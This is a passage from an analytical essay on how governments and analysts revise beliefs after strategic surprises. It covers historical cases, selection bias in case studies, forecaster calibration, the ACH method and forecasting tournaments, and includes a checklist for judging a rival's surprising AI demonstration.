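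Ronald Reagan is the clearest exception, since he changed his mind about the Soviet Union while his defence secretary did not. People who were not hawks also kept their earlier views. Vance called the invasion of Afghanistan an aberration, and Mearsheimer interpreted the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as further support for the explanation he had given in 2014.

### Policy often moves further than belief

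The United States tripled its defence budget after the invasion of South Korea, although the evidence for a worldwide Soviet offensive was weak. Germany announced a €100 billion military fund three days after the invasion of Ukraine. Part of such a response can be a sensible precaution, and part may be something officials already wanted, as with the American buildup that NSC-68 had proposed before the Korean War.

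Policy can also lag behind the evidence. After the Soviet atomic test, Truman proposed a smaller military budget than he had the year before. After Crimea, the United States and its allies did fairly little to arm Ukraine. Dramatic responses may be easier to remember, because they leave behind armies, alliances and many books.

### Why famous cases can mislead

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows how badly the choice of cases can distort a study's conclusions. Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth had often studied a few successful countries, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All of these countries controlled or suppressed their labour movements, so several scholars concluded that doing so helped them grow.

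Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. In East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7%, and growth was slightly lower where repression was higher. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. She adds that such a simple test cannot disprove the theory that labour repression speeds growth, but the wider sample does not show the pattern that had made the theory look obvious.

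Readers cannot use the table to estimate how often surprises change beliefs, because historians return to cases like Korea and Sputnik precisely because so much changed afterwards. Suppose a hundred events surprise great powers and only ten of them change anyone's view of a rival. If historians remember nine of those ten and nine of the other ninety, half of the surprises they remember will have changed minds, compared with one in ten of all surprises.

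A fairer sample would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the dataset of Soviet interventions in the late 1970s that Yarhi-Milo cites. A researcher could check whether Carter, Vance and Brzezinski revised their views after each intervention, including those now forgotten.

*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies, argues that selection bias should worry even researchers who do not want to generalise. It also warns that arguments about bias often stall because people disagree about the right comparison. The same difficulty arises with the invasion of Afghanistan, which looks rare and revealing beside other Soviet interventions in poor countries, but less so beside the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, where Moscow was also protecting a Communist government on its border.

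The choice of cases is less of a problem for claims about a single event. If Soviet minutes show that Gromyko saw little to gain in Afghanistan, that finding holds regardless of how the case was chosen.

The available records are also uneven. German documents became available after Germany lost a war, and most of the useful Soviet ones did after the Soviet Union collapsed. Among the invasions, historians can therefore check the alarm against internal records only for Prague, Korea and Afghanistan. The records largely support the alarm over Prague, but not the widest fears over Korea and Afghanistan. Three cases are too few to say how often alarm is justified, and governments that collapsed may have behaved differently from those that survived.

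Hindsight makes the likelihoods look clearer than they were. Once a reader knows that Hitler went on to invade Poland, it is hard to see how the occupation of Prague could have looked like anything but a step towards war. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, suggest a partial remedy. People readily find reasons for the explanation they favour, but they can also find reasons against it if required to. An analyst looking back at Prague should therefore have to write down why a Germany with limited aims might have occupied it.

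### Questions to ask after a surprising AI demonstration

The cases suggest an order in which an analyst might work.

1. Who did it, and on whose authority? If a company built the system, the analyst should ask whether officials paid for the work, directed it or chose the date of the announcement.

2. What did each hypothesis predict? The analyst should write down how likely the demonstration was if the rival wanted security, profit or dominance, and leave room for an accident or some explanation nobody has thought of. It is best to do this before hearing what colleagues think.

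3. How far was it off the trend? A figure in months, like Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview, is more useful than an adjective. A result that lies on the trend may shock people who were not following the trend, but it should not alarm those who were.

4. What changed in capability? This depends on who can use the system, what defences it can overcome and how soon others will have it. A model that anyone can download may be more dangerous this year than a better one that its maker keeps locked up.

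5. What changed in intentions? The new capability is not evidence for this by itself. Better evidence would be an order to the armed forces, a secret programme that came to light, or a decision to withhold warnings from the countries most at risk.

6. Which precautions are worth taking anyway? Repairing software is useful against criminals, accidents and hostile states, and it threatens nobody. Sabotaging a rival's data centre makes sense only under a much narrower set of beliefs.

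7. What future observation would reverse the revision? Suppose the analyst has raised the chance that a rival is preparing an attack from 25% to 40%. An observation that was half as likely if the rival was preparing as if it was not would bring the estimate back to 25%. Early warning to foreign software makers might qualify. The analyst should name the observation in advance and set a date for checking.

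The analyst should consider capability before intentions to avoid counting the same evidence twice. This order does not suit every emergency, and a minister with only an hour should take the easy precautions first and judge the rival's character later.

### Do structured methods improve judgement?

Officials tend to be overconfident when they estimate probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about world affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true about 57% of the time. About 96% would have done better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

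They were especially prone to believing false statements. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, an error of 33 percentage points, compared with 22 points for statements they gave a 10% chance, which were true 32% of the time. This bias could lead officials to accept an alarming explanation too quickly, but it could equally lead them to accept a reassuring one.

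These were quick survey answers, not considered intelligence reports. The article also cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Training that only told people to be less sure could make such analysts worse. But two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among the officials in the survey.

Intelligence services have relied more on a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks highest.

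The grid makes an analyst consider several explanations, which would have been useful in 1950. It also encourages the analyst to set aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. But the scoring doesn't count evidence in favour of a hypothesis. If four reports strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it, ACH can rank it below an explanation that has almost no support but only a mild contradiction. The method also doesn't account for how probable each hypothesis was at the start.

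Dhami (2019) examined the written work of fifty British intelligence analysts in a randomised test of ACH. Half of them first learned the method and were told to use it. All fifty read about a prisoner from an invented region with four tribes. They were given each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe, and had to estimate the probability that the prisoner belonged to each one.

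| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |

Random guesses would have had an average error of 33 points. With 25 analysts in each group, the difference in error could easily be due to chance. But there was no sign that ACH made the estimates more accurate, even though the analysts who used it were much better at judging which characteristics were informative. Dhami also found that these analysts skipped some of the steps, and found mixed evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias.

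Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% was much simpler and worked better, cutting the average error by about a third. Analysts facing a real surprise attack have no table of frequencies to work from, so the experiment cannot show how ACH performs in a crisis. It does suggest that analysts should at least check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

The evidence for training forecasters is better. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which volunteers forecast events such as elections and missile tests. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to training of an hour or less. They learned to start from how often similar events had happened, update in proportion to the evidence and watch for common biases.

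The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If someone gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, the gap is 0.4 and the score is 0.16. Trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also improved accuracy.

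Training produced modest but consistent gains. In the final year, forecasts that people explained by comparison with similar past events were more accurate than the rest. This is a reason to ask how often a rival has done something like this before, and how far a new AI system departs from the trend.

The tournament's questions all had answers that arrived on a known date, usually within months, but the question of whether Putin was an expansionist has no such date. A forecaster who is good at predicting missile tests may be no better than anyone else at judging motives. An analyst can reduce this problem by turning a belief about intentions into checkable predictions, such as whether Russian troops will return to the Estonian border within six months of a ceasefire.

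### Are invented likelihoods falsely precise?

Many intelligence officers dislike putting numbers on such judgements. They argue that nobody knows whether an expansionist state was three or four times as likely to attack, and that writing down a figure makes a guess look like a measurement.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested part of this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from the same tournament. They rounded the forecasts to match the vaguer language that officials use and measured how much this reduced their accuracy. Rounding to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", made the average Brier score 31% worse, and rounding to three levels of confidence made it 12% worse.

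Rounding forecasts to seven categories reduced accuracy by less than 2% on average, although the best forecasters lost much more. For most analysts, then, a rough figure is better than a vague phrase, but they would gain little from arguing over whether a chance is 62% or 64%. In an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Mellers accepted that concerns about false precision "can be real", but said that using too few categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate.

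Readers can also misunderstand estimates expressed in words. Friedman and colleagues recall that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a planned landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. The Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable.

The tournament tested forecasts of events, most of them a few months ahead, so its results don't prove that analysts can estimate likelihood ratios for a rival's intentions. The better defence of using such ratios is that analysts can try a range of figures and see whether the choice matters.

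Suppose advisers start with a 25% chance that a rival is expansionist and cannot agree whether an attack was twice or ten times as likely from an expansionist state as from one that is not. Their estimate after the attack should then be between 40% and 77%. If a precaution is worth taking at 10%, they can recommend it without settling the disagreement. If a more drastic step is worth taking only above 60%, the decision depends on whether the attack was more than 4.5 times as likely from an expansionist state. They can then argue about that, and if they still cannot agree, they should tell the minister that the evidence does not settle the question.
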